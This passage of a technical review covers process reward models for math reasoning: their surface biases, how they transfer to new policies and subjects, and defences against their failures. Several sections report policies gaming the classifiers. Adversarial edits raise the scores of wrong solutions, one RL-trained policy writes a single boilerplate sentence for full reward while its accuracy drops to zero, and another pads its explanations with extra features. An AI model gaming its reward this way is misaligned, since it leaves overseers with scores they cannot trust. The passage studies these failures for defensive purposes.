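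Skywork's classifier chose solutions almost as well when the question was left out of its input. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of rollout-trained classifiers, choosing by the last step's score alone worked best, although this makes the choice depend on a step that contains the answer. Removing a cue doesn't always improve the choices. When the CoLD team raised the constant α to 0.1, a thousand times the best value, the chosen solutions became much shorter and accuracy on MATH fell from 49.2% to 38.8%, below that of the uncorrected classifier.

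A surface cue is reliable only while the policy keeps writing like the one that produced the training data. Suppose a classifier has learned to score steps containing a certain phrase 0.99 because such steps were almost always correct in training. If a new policy uses the phrase in every step and gets 90% of its steps right, the phrase no longer distinguishes correct steps from incorrect ones, but the classifier still scores every step 0.99. Training a policy to get high scores encourages this change, and a search program that keeps the highest-scoring candidates has a milder version of the same effect.

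### Choosing solutions to exploit the scores

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) started with correct GSM8K solutions and searched for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the score from Qwen's released classifier. They measured how much the score could rise. Their search keeps the strongest edit of each type, not just the strongest overall, which shows whether a classifier has one weakness or several.

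The result depended mostly on how the program combined the step scores. With their average, the search found 44 successful edits, affecting about 17% of 107 problems, and the largest gain was 0.294. With the minimum, it found one. A little algebra explains the difference. If a solution has *k* steps with an average score of *r̄*, then adding *m* steps with an average of *ū* changes the solution's average by

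$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u-\bar r)$$

Adding steps to a solution raises its average score whenever the new steps score higher on average than the old ones. For example, four steps with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10 average 0.71, and four more steps at 0.95 raise the average to 0.83. The minimum stays at 0.10, and the product falls from 0.077 to 0.063. Extra steps can therefore inflate an average, but not the product or the minimum, which are the usual ways of combining scores.

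Using the minimum step score is not a complete defence, because an edit can also change the lowest-scoring step. On MATH problems, 19 edits raised the minimum, but by 0.020 at most, compared with 0.232 for the average. RLHFlow's classifier scored hundreds of wrong solutions higher, but never by more than 0.005. Shihab and Afrin warn against treating such small gains as real exploits. With Qwen's classifier, only 3.7% of GSM8K problems had an edit that raised the average by more than 0.1.

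Tiwari and colleagues went further by optimizing added text directly against each classifier. On eight flawed solutions held out from the optimization, the average score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter classifier rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The score from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter classifier rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the score from Qwen's classifier fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.25. Eight solutions are too few for reliable estimates, but the results suggest that the smallest classifier is also the easiest to fool.

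### Training a policy on the scores

Reinforcement learning puts a classifier under more sustained optimization pressure than choosing among a few candidates does. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 2024 AIME problems, with PRM scores as the only reward.

With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter classifier, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With Qwen's classifier, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error for the classifier to reject, and neither does the single sensible step that a policy in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* learned to write.

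To find out how much of the gain in Skywork's reward came from style, the team had a language model rephrase the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems. The average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rephrasing the solutions lowered it to 0.472. The team therefore attributes 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395) to style. The other 57% is better described as reward for content that the classifier wrongly approves of, since the policy's accuracy rules out improved reasoning.

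Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the average score from Skywork's larger classifier by only 0.02. Passing a rewording test on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will score text that a policy has learned to write for it. However, both collapses happened on problems far too hard for the policy. If it could hardly ever find a right answer, training could increase the reward only by other means. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues rewarded a policy with Qwen's classifier on easier problems and reported no collapse this severe.

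### Verifiers that err towards acceptance

The damage may depend on the direction of a verifier's mistakes. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues tested this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), using a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly. Most of their verifiers are hand-written programs and one is a language-model judge, but none are step classifiers.

The task is to explain why an access policy, a set of rules about who may do what, allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, a program can work out exactly which features caused each decision. The true reward is high if the explanation cites those features and no others. The team started from a 4-billion-parameter model with a true reward of 0.731, trained it for 150 steps against each verifier, and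 measured the true reward afterwards.

| Reward used in training | Errs towards | True reward after training (each run) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Neither | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | Acceptance | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | Acceptance | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks that the explanation omits no relevant feature | Acceptance | 0.692 |
| Language-model judge | Rejection | 0.865 |
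| Random citation errors, 5% | Rejection | 0.821 |
| Random citation errors, 15% | Rejection | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random citation errors, 30% | Rejection | 0.641 |

The policy exploited the verifiers in the third and fourth rows. Under the verifier that checks whether the cited features are enough, it learned to cite almost every feature, which is always enough. The verifier's score was 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The decision-only verifier did harm by giving nearly every explanation full marks at once, which left 137 of the 150 training steps with no differences in score to learn from.

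The policy didn't exploit any of the verifiers that erred towards rejection, but with random errors of 15% or 30%, it still ended below where it started, at about the level of the exploited runs. The team's claim about the direction of errors concerns damage relative to how often a verifier ranks two explanations in the wrong order. For the same rate of wrong rankings, verifiers that erred towards acceptance did 2.3 times as much damage as those that erred towards rejection.

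A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency check caused damage in all ten runs of this implementation, but only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original. The direction of the effect therefore seems more reliable than its size.

If this carries over to step classifiers, those that accept many wrong steps, as Qwen's does on PRMBench, would be riskier to use as rewards. But a classifier's average tendency is a poor guide to what a policy will find, because the policy needs only one kind of wrong solution that scores well and that it can produce reliably. In Li, Yu and colleagues' benchmark, a Skywork classifier accepted less than a quarter of the correct steps, yet a policy still learned to raise the reward from Skywork's smallest classifier.

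### Defences

CoLD can correct for length bias because tokens are easy to count, so the training loss can use length directly. Developers would need a similar measure for each additional cue, and they can't write one for a cue nobody has noticed. CoLD's bias estimator may also remove real information along with the bias. When Zheng and colleagues left out the noise that hides a step's meaning from the estimator, accuracy on MATH fell from 49.2% to 47.2%.

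**Harder negatives.** Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned Qwen's classifier on the successful edits from half of their problems, then repeated the search on the other half. The search succeeded on 8 of 54 problems before fine-tuning and on 2 to 4 afterwards, depending on the run. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. The classifier also became better at ranking right solutions above wrong ones, but its scores became slightly less accurate as probabilities.

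Fine-tuning on randomly chosen edits worked at least as well as fine-tuning on edits from the diverse search, so the search was not responsible for the improvement. Fine-tuning on clean solutions alone changed nothing. All the successful edits belonged to one type, so the repair may not protect against another. Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of edit types tested does not by itself limit how severe the worst remaining weakness can be. In their simulation, repairing 96% of the types still left a weakness 62% as severe as the original worst one. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues retrained on right and wrong next steps, which lowered false accepts but raised false alarms.

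*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses outcome checks to limit when the classifier has any influence. It builds on GRPO, a training method in which the policy writes a group of solutions to each problem and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. If all the solutions get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. With answer checking, this happens whenever the whole group is wrong. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time and writes eight solutions, they are all wrong 66% of the time. For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the whole group was wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

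VeriGate uses the answer check whenever a group contains both right and wrong solutions, and turns to the step classifier only when all are wrong. For step *j* of solution *i*, it adds up the scores of that step and all later ones, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j} r_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Training makes steps with a positive *A* more likely. If some habit raised every total in the group by the same amount, *A* would not change, so training would not reinforce the habit.

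Agrawal and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter policy in several ways, using Qwen's 7-billion-parameter classifier for the step scores. The last column is the plain average over six benchmarks.

| Reward | MATH (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone (GRPO) | 39.8 | 24.8 |
| Answer check alone (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 44.4 | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores alone | 14.2 | 10.0 |
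| VeriGate's step rewards without the gate | 34.0 | 21.7 |
| Product of step scores with the gate | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate | 41.6 | 27.8 |

The gate accounts for most of the difference. Without it, using the product of the step scores as the reward gave less than half the accuracy of using the answer check. With it, the product did about as well as the better of the two answer-only methods. VeriGate's finer step rewards add about one more point. VeriGate's overall gain over GRPO is 3.0 points, more than two thirds of which comes from one benchmark of American competition problems. The reported gain of about 20% is an average of relative changes. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, VeriGate gained 1.6 points, and even the ungated product lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point, so larger policies may be less prone to this collapse.

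Scores from a second classifier give some evidence that VeriGate's policy relied less on cues. Solutions from the policy trained on the product of Qwen's scores averaged 0.51 with Qwen's classifier but 0.03 with Math-Shepherd's, which wasn't used in that training. Solutions from VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 with Qwen's classifier and 0.14 with Math-Shepherd's. But both policies got under 2% of the answers right in this comparison, so VeriGate's higher score from Math-Shepherd's classifier didn't come with better answers.

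The normalization also leaves the length cue in place. Suppose a group contains two wrong solutions, one with four steps and one with eight, and every step scores 0.6. Each step's total is the sum of the scores from that step onward, so the first steps get 2.4 and 4.8. The mean total across all 12 steps is 2.3, but the average is 1.5 for the short solution and 2.7 for the long one, so training favours the long one although its steps scored no better. A policy could raise its rewards on hard problems by writing more steps, and the proof that *A* ignores uniform shifts doesn't cover this case. Averaging over the remaining steps instead of summing would remove the advantage, but Agrawal and colleagues don't report testing it.

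## Transfer to new policies, harder problems and other subjects

Developers usually also use a step classifier on solutions unlike those it was trained on. They may pair it with another policy, which words its reasoning and divides it into steps differently. They may give it harder problems, where checking a step takes more knowledge and computation. They may use it in another subject, such as law, where a step with no calculation can be wrong because it misstates a rule. Many published tests change two of these conditions at once, which makes it hard to tell which change lowered the score.

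### Solutions from another policy

When a new policy solves familiar problems, a classifier has to recognize the same mistakes in different writing. PRM800K is a good starting point for testing this because one generator wrote all its solutions. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned that generator to put each small step on its own line, and its solution to the tan 100° problem runs to more than 20 lines. Qwen and Llama models wrote ProcessBench's solutions, which usually have far fewer steps.

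On the MATH part of ProcessBench, Qwen's PRM800K classifier located the first error in 48.0% of the faulty solutions and passed 90.1% of the correct ones, so much of what it learned from GPT-4's solutions carries over to other policies. Nobody seems to have published the same classifier's score on new GPT-4 solutions to the same problems, so it is unknown how much accuracy it loses when the policy changes.

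Zhang and colleagues also used this classifier for best-of-8 selection with two Qwen policies. The table lists MMLU STEM, which includes science questions, separately from the average of the other six benchmarks.

| Selection method | 7B policy, six benchmarks (%) | 72B policy, six benchmarks (%) | 7B policy, MMLU STEM (%) | 72B policy, MMLU STEM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.0 | 67.8 | 73.8 | 84.9 |
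| PRM800K classifier, 7B | 64.0 | 68.2 | 70.9 | 76.6 |
| Released classifier, 7B | 66.4 | 68.8 | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| Released classifier, 72B | 67.3 | 68.8 | 81.1 | 82.3 |

On the six benchmarks, the PRM800K classifier did slightly better relative to the vote with the stronger policy than with the weaker one. Its large loss was on MMLU STEM, where the subject also changes. The released classifiers are a weaker test of transfer to a new policy because their training solutions came from Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, apparently including both policies in the table.

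The same team also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose policy from outside that mix. When the released classifiers chose each next step from eight candidates, 63.5% of the answers were right with the 7-billion-parameter classifier and 66.6% with the larger one, compared with 62.5% for a majority vote among eight solutions. The policy still belongs to the Qwen family, so its style may have been fairly similar to that of the training data.

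Training also changes a policy. Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning in which a reward model picks the best of 96 samples (whole solutions for the ORM, single steps for the PRM) and the policy trains on the picks. In the runs that began from a policy fine-tuned on human-written solutions, they kept the same reward model throughout, because retraining it had made no significant difference in preliminary experiments. Final-answer error still fell, from 14.8% to 12.7% with the ORM and from 14.1% to 12.9% with the PRM.

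This is weak evidence that a fixed classifier stays accurate as the policy changes. Each round of training restarted from the same fine-tuned weights, so the policy could not drift far, and all the problems were at grade-school level. In the runs that began from a prompted model, the reward model was retrained after every round. Later policies trained directly on classifier scores drifted far enough to exploit those scores.

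Reasoning models are a bigger change of style, since they write at length, backtrack and correct themselves. There is little evidence on them. Yang, He and colleagues found that Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter classifier accepted most self-corrected solutions, but also many steps that they counted as wrong. Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 answers per law question from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and found that a vote weighted by their own classifier, VersaPRM, did slightly better than a plain vote. With about 145 questions, each additional right answer raises accuracy by 0.7 points, so the gain could come from a handful of questions.

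### Harder problems

On harder problems, a classifier has to check deeper mathematics with the same computation per token and stay accurate over more steps. ProcessBench shows how performance changes from GSM8K to Omni-MATH under different training recipes. The last row gives results for o1-mini, which writes out its checks.

| Verifier | Errors located, GSM8K → Omni-MATH (%) | Correct solutions passed, GSM8K → Omni-MATH (%) | Fall in F1 |
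|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels, 7B | 62.3 → 12.1 | 91.2 → 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Language-model judge, 7B | 44.0 → 22.3 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 24.8 |
| Human labels, 7B | 53.1 → 29.8 | 95.3 → 86.1 | 23.9 |
| Consensus filtering, 7B | 72.0 → 55.2 | 96.4 → 83.0 | 16.1 |
| Consensus filtering, 72B | 78.7 → 64.8 | 97.9 → 78.8 | 16.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 88.9 → 74.8 | 97.9 → 91.7 | 10.8 |

How steeply performance falls as problems get harder depends on the label source, not on backbone size. The two classifiers trained on filtered labels lose the same 16 points, although one has ten times as many parameters. A larger backbone raises F1 by about five points on both the easiest and the hardest problems.

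Longer solutions explain part of the decline, because each extra step is another chance for a false alarm. The released 7-billion-parameter classifier passes 96.4% of the correct GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps. If its false alarms are independent, it wrongly flags about 0.7% of correct steps. At that rate it would pass 94% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. It actually passes 85.5%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.8% per step. Length therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the drop, and the classifier is also worse at judging each step. Some of the apparent decline may also come from the benchmark, since experts often disagreed about the first error on the hardest problems.

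Best-of-N gives a different ranking on hard competition problems. Zhang and colleagues took 64 solutions per problem from the 7-billion-parameter policy. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, 15 had at least one correct solution. Majority voting picked a correct answer for 5 of these, the two released step classifiers for 6 and 7, and Qwen's 72-billion-parameter outcome model for 11. On 40 problems from the AMC, another American competition, majority voting did best with 31 correct answers, against 27 and 29 for the step classifiers and 30 for the outcome model. These sets are too small to establish an order, but the results provide no evidence that locating errors well leads to better choices on the hardest problems.

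Lightman and colleagues found a steadier advantage for step labels when the policy stayed the same. They divided MATH problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them, and the PRM beat the ORM in every group. On the easiest group, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples grew, because larger samples contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly. The PRM's accuracy did not fall. The training data covered the same range of difficulty as the test, so the result concerns hard problems similar to those seen in training.

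In an older test, Uesato and colleagues took models trained on grade-school problems and evaluated them on the pre-algebra part of MATH without further training. The final-answer error of their best policy with majority voting rose from 17.8% to 64.6%. All their models had errors between 60% and 70%, and the type of supervision had no visible effect. Because a vote chose the answers, the test measures how well the policies transferred, not the reward models.

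### Other subjects

A classifier can still check arithmetic and notice contradictions in another subject, but it also needs facts that its backbone may not have learned. Lightman and colleagues tested their large PRM and ORM on recent American exams, including AP exams, which are university-level tests for high-school students. The exams appeared after the team had compiled the pretraining data. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

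| Exam | Questions | Majority vote (%) | ORM (%) | PRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The paper's text gives the number of questions as 224, but the rows add up to 234, and the PRM's total of 72.9% fits 234. The PRM got about 27 more answers right than the vote. About 17 of these came from the AMC, a mathematics competition, and only about 7 from the 105 chemistry and physics questions. The ORM did worse than the vote on all three AP exams. The PRM therefore still worked after a modest change of subject, but the evidence outside mathematics is a handful of questions, many of which probably involved calculation. The solutions also came from the same generator as those in PRM800K.

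Zeng and colleagues tested a wider range of subjects, using up to 150 questions from each of 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. They sampled solutions from Llama 3.1 8B and took a majority vote over 16 of them, weighting each by its lowest step score. The scores came from two mathematics classifiers, the Math-Shepherd classifier and a Qwen classifier that the paper describes as trained on PRM800K.

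| Subject | Plain vote (%) | Gain with Math-Shepherd (points) | Gain with Qwen's classifier (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

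The gains are largest in mathematics and in the two sciences that use the most mathematics. In other subjects, most gains are one question or less, which is no more than chance would produce. The classifiers rarely made the vote worse, however, so a developer who uses one this way outside its subject mostly wastes computation.

### Training on many subjects

Zeng and colleagues then trained VersaPRM on solutions to 5,750 questions from all 14 subjects. It beat the mathematics classifiers in every subject. In law, they report a gain of 7.9% over the plain vote, compared with 1.3% for Qwen's classifier, presumably with more than 16 solutions per question. The mathematics classifiers' weaker results in law therefore can't be explained by a lack of better answers among the samples.

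VersaPRM's training data covered subjects besides mathematics, but it also resembled the test data, because the solutions came from the same policy and the questions from the same benchmark. To separate these effects, the team trained one classifier on the mathematics part of the data and another on a random part of the same size, so both were trained on the policy's style and the question format. The classifier trained on mixed subjects did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the variety of subjects itself helped.

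The labels came from Llama 3.1 70B, which was given the correct answer and written definitions of good and bad steps. The team checked 90 solutions and agreed with 83% of the model's "all correct" labels and 70% of its "contains an error" labels. Without the answer and the definitions, agreement on the solutions it had first labeled correct fell to 7%. A labeling model may therefore need reference answers in subjects where it can't rely on calculation. The team also had the model insert mistakes into 73,829 steps, but training on these brought no significant improvement.

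The starting weights that work best for mathematics may not suit other subjects. VersaPRM started from a Llama classifier trained on PRM800K, and a version that started from a mathematics-tuned Qwen classifier did worse. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the Qwen backbone's limited general knowledge. Earlier training on PRM800K still helped the Llama version in mathematics and did no harm in other subjects. They also compared low-rank adaptation with full fine-tuning on the same step labels, which no other study has done directly. Full fine-tuning did worse, although they suspect that poorly chosen settings caused overfitting.

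Zhang and colleagues' results on MMLU STEM partly fit the explanation about general knowledge. With the 72-billion-parameter policy, RLHFlow's two classifiers, built on general-purpose Llama 3.1, scored 83.4% and 84.6%, close to the 84.9% from voting. Classifiers built on Qwen's 7-billion-parameter mathematics models scored between 76% and 80%. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, though, the Llama-based classifiers had no advantage over the Qwen-based ones.

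A labeling method can also fail to transfer. In mathematics, Qwen got the best results by marking a step correct if any of eight rollouts reached the right answer. Chan and colleagues used biology questions with yes-or-no answers, which a model guessing at random will get right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. The mathematics rule would therefore mark almost every step correct. Chan and colleagues instead required a success rate of one half, but this still labels a random guesser's steps almost at random, which may be one reason to combine rollouts with a judge, as they do.

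### Tool use

Nath and colleagues tested step classifiers on ToolComp, a benchmark of 485 tasks that require a chain of tool calls. They generated training tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, had GPT-4o mark and rewrite the wrong steps, and trained a PRM and an ORM on the results. Each model then chose the best of 30 attempts per task.

When choosing among attempts from the original Llama model, the PRM was right 42.7% of the time and the ORM 23.9%. Fine-tuning the policy on the corrected attempts raised the PRM's accuracy to 60.3%, about 11 points above the ORM's. Step supervision therefore helps beyond mathematics if the training data come from the new task. The experiment didn't test whether a classifier trained on mathematics would work on tool use.

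The usual way of combining step scores did not transfer. The 60.3% comes from taking the highest step score in each attempt. Taking the average gave 25.7%, the minimum 23.7% and the product 23.1%, all far below the ORM. Nath and colleagues explain that the minimum and the average lower the scores of attempts that recover from a wrong step, while the product gives higher scores to short attempts. The highest score usually fell on a late step, where the outcome is easier to see, so this rule makes the PRM behave more like an outcome model. The team compared the four rules on the same benchmark it reports, which slightly inflates the best result, but this can't explain a gap of more than 34 points.

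### What theory can guarantee

The main theorem of *VeriBound* concerns a classifier trained on formally verified steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on a new task is at most

$$\hat R+\Delta+D+2DL+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log(4\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}+2\mathfrak R_m$$

Here R̂ is the error on the training data, Δ is the share of training labels that are wrong, and *m* is the number of labelled steps. *D* is the total variation distance between the distributions of training steps and new steps, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. *L* measures how sharply the classifier's score can change between similar steps. KL measures how far training moved the weights from their starting distribution, and the last term measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The proof also assumes that the same standard of correctness applies to both tasks and that training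 steps are independent draws, although steps from the same solution are related.

The bound is uninformative in the case it is meant to explain. Kamoi and colleagues trained on formal proofs and tested on ordinary prose. Nearly every training step is in formal notation and almost no test step is, so *D* is close to 1. The error can't exceed 1, and *D* alone brings the bound close to 1 before the other terms are added.

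The KL term causes a separate problem, even for similar tasks. With the 40,000 labelled steps of Kamoi and colleagues and a network of 8 billion weights, if each weight added only 0.001 to the KL, the total would be 8 million and the square-root term would be about 10. Keeping that term below 0.1 would require a KL of less than 800. *VeriBound* reports no KL value for its 8-billion-parameter model.

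The paper's experiments don't support its theorem. Under the theorem, raising *D* from 0.05 to 0.30 must raise the bound by at least 0.25, but the reported bound rises by only 0.084. The paper also reports errors of about 0.08 for a classifier, even though it gives the classifier's accuracy as 78.6%. The theorem identifies two factors that matter, label accuracy and the distance between tasks, but a developer can't use it to predict how well a classifier will transfer.

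*Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves a lower bound on the training data a step verifier needs. The proof uses many problems, each with an ambiguous step that is wrong in some problems and correct in others. Accepting a wrong step is an error. If the verifier rejects a correct one, the generator writes only bad steps from then on, so the system must accept a wrong step or give up. With too few training examples, many ambiguous steps of both kinds are missing from the training data, and the verifier can only guess whether they are correct.

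This is a worst case, in which training on one problem doesn't help with the next. Real subjects overlap partially. A classifier that has learned to check multiplication can use that skill in physics, but it can't learn a rule of contract law from PRM800K.

### Design choices under shift

Hardly any study varies a design choice while changing only the policy, so the table's last column covers harder problems and other subjects. "Not measured" means no published test seems to exist.

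| Design choice | Effect on familiar problems | Effect under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Classification head or predicted token | No comparison on identical data | Not measured |
| Ranking loss instead of cross-entropy, rollout labels | 2.7 points better in best-of-N | Harder problems: worse at locating errors on olympiad sets. Other subjects: not measured |
| Pairwise retraining on human labels | Fewer false accepts, more false alarms | OlympiadBench: slightly more errors located, but 72.6% of correct solutions passed, down from 85.5%. Subjects beyond mathematics and programming: not measured |
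| Labelling every step instead of stopping at the first error | About 1 point better on MATH, and no better with equal numbers of labels | Harder problems: at most two more right answers out of 30. Other subjects: not measured |
| Rollout labels instead of human labels | GSM8K F1 of 74.0 against 68.2 | Omni-MATH F1 of 19.8 against 44.3. Other subjects: not measured |
| Consensus filtering instead of human labels | GSM8K F1 of 82.4 against 68.2 | Omni-MATH F1 of 66.3 against 44.3. MMLU STEM: 3.6 points better with a 7B policy, level with a 72B policy |
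| Class weights or a new threshold | Similar effects in theory | The best threshold should change with solution length and error rate. Cost of keeping the old one: not measured |
| 72B backbone instead of 7B | GSM8K F1 up 4.9 points | Omni-MATH F1 up 4.8 points. MMLU STEM up about 6 points |
| Mathematics-tuned backbone instead of a general one | Better at detecting errors | Other subjects: worse in one test, which also changed the model family |
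| Step labels from many subjects instead of mathematics alone | Slightly better in mathematics | Better outside mathematics |
| Low-rank adaptation instead of full fine-tuning | Better in one test | Better in the same test |
| Product of step scores instead of another rule | Within 1 point of the minimum on MATH | Tool use: 23.1%, against 60.3% for the maximum |
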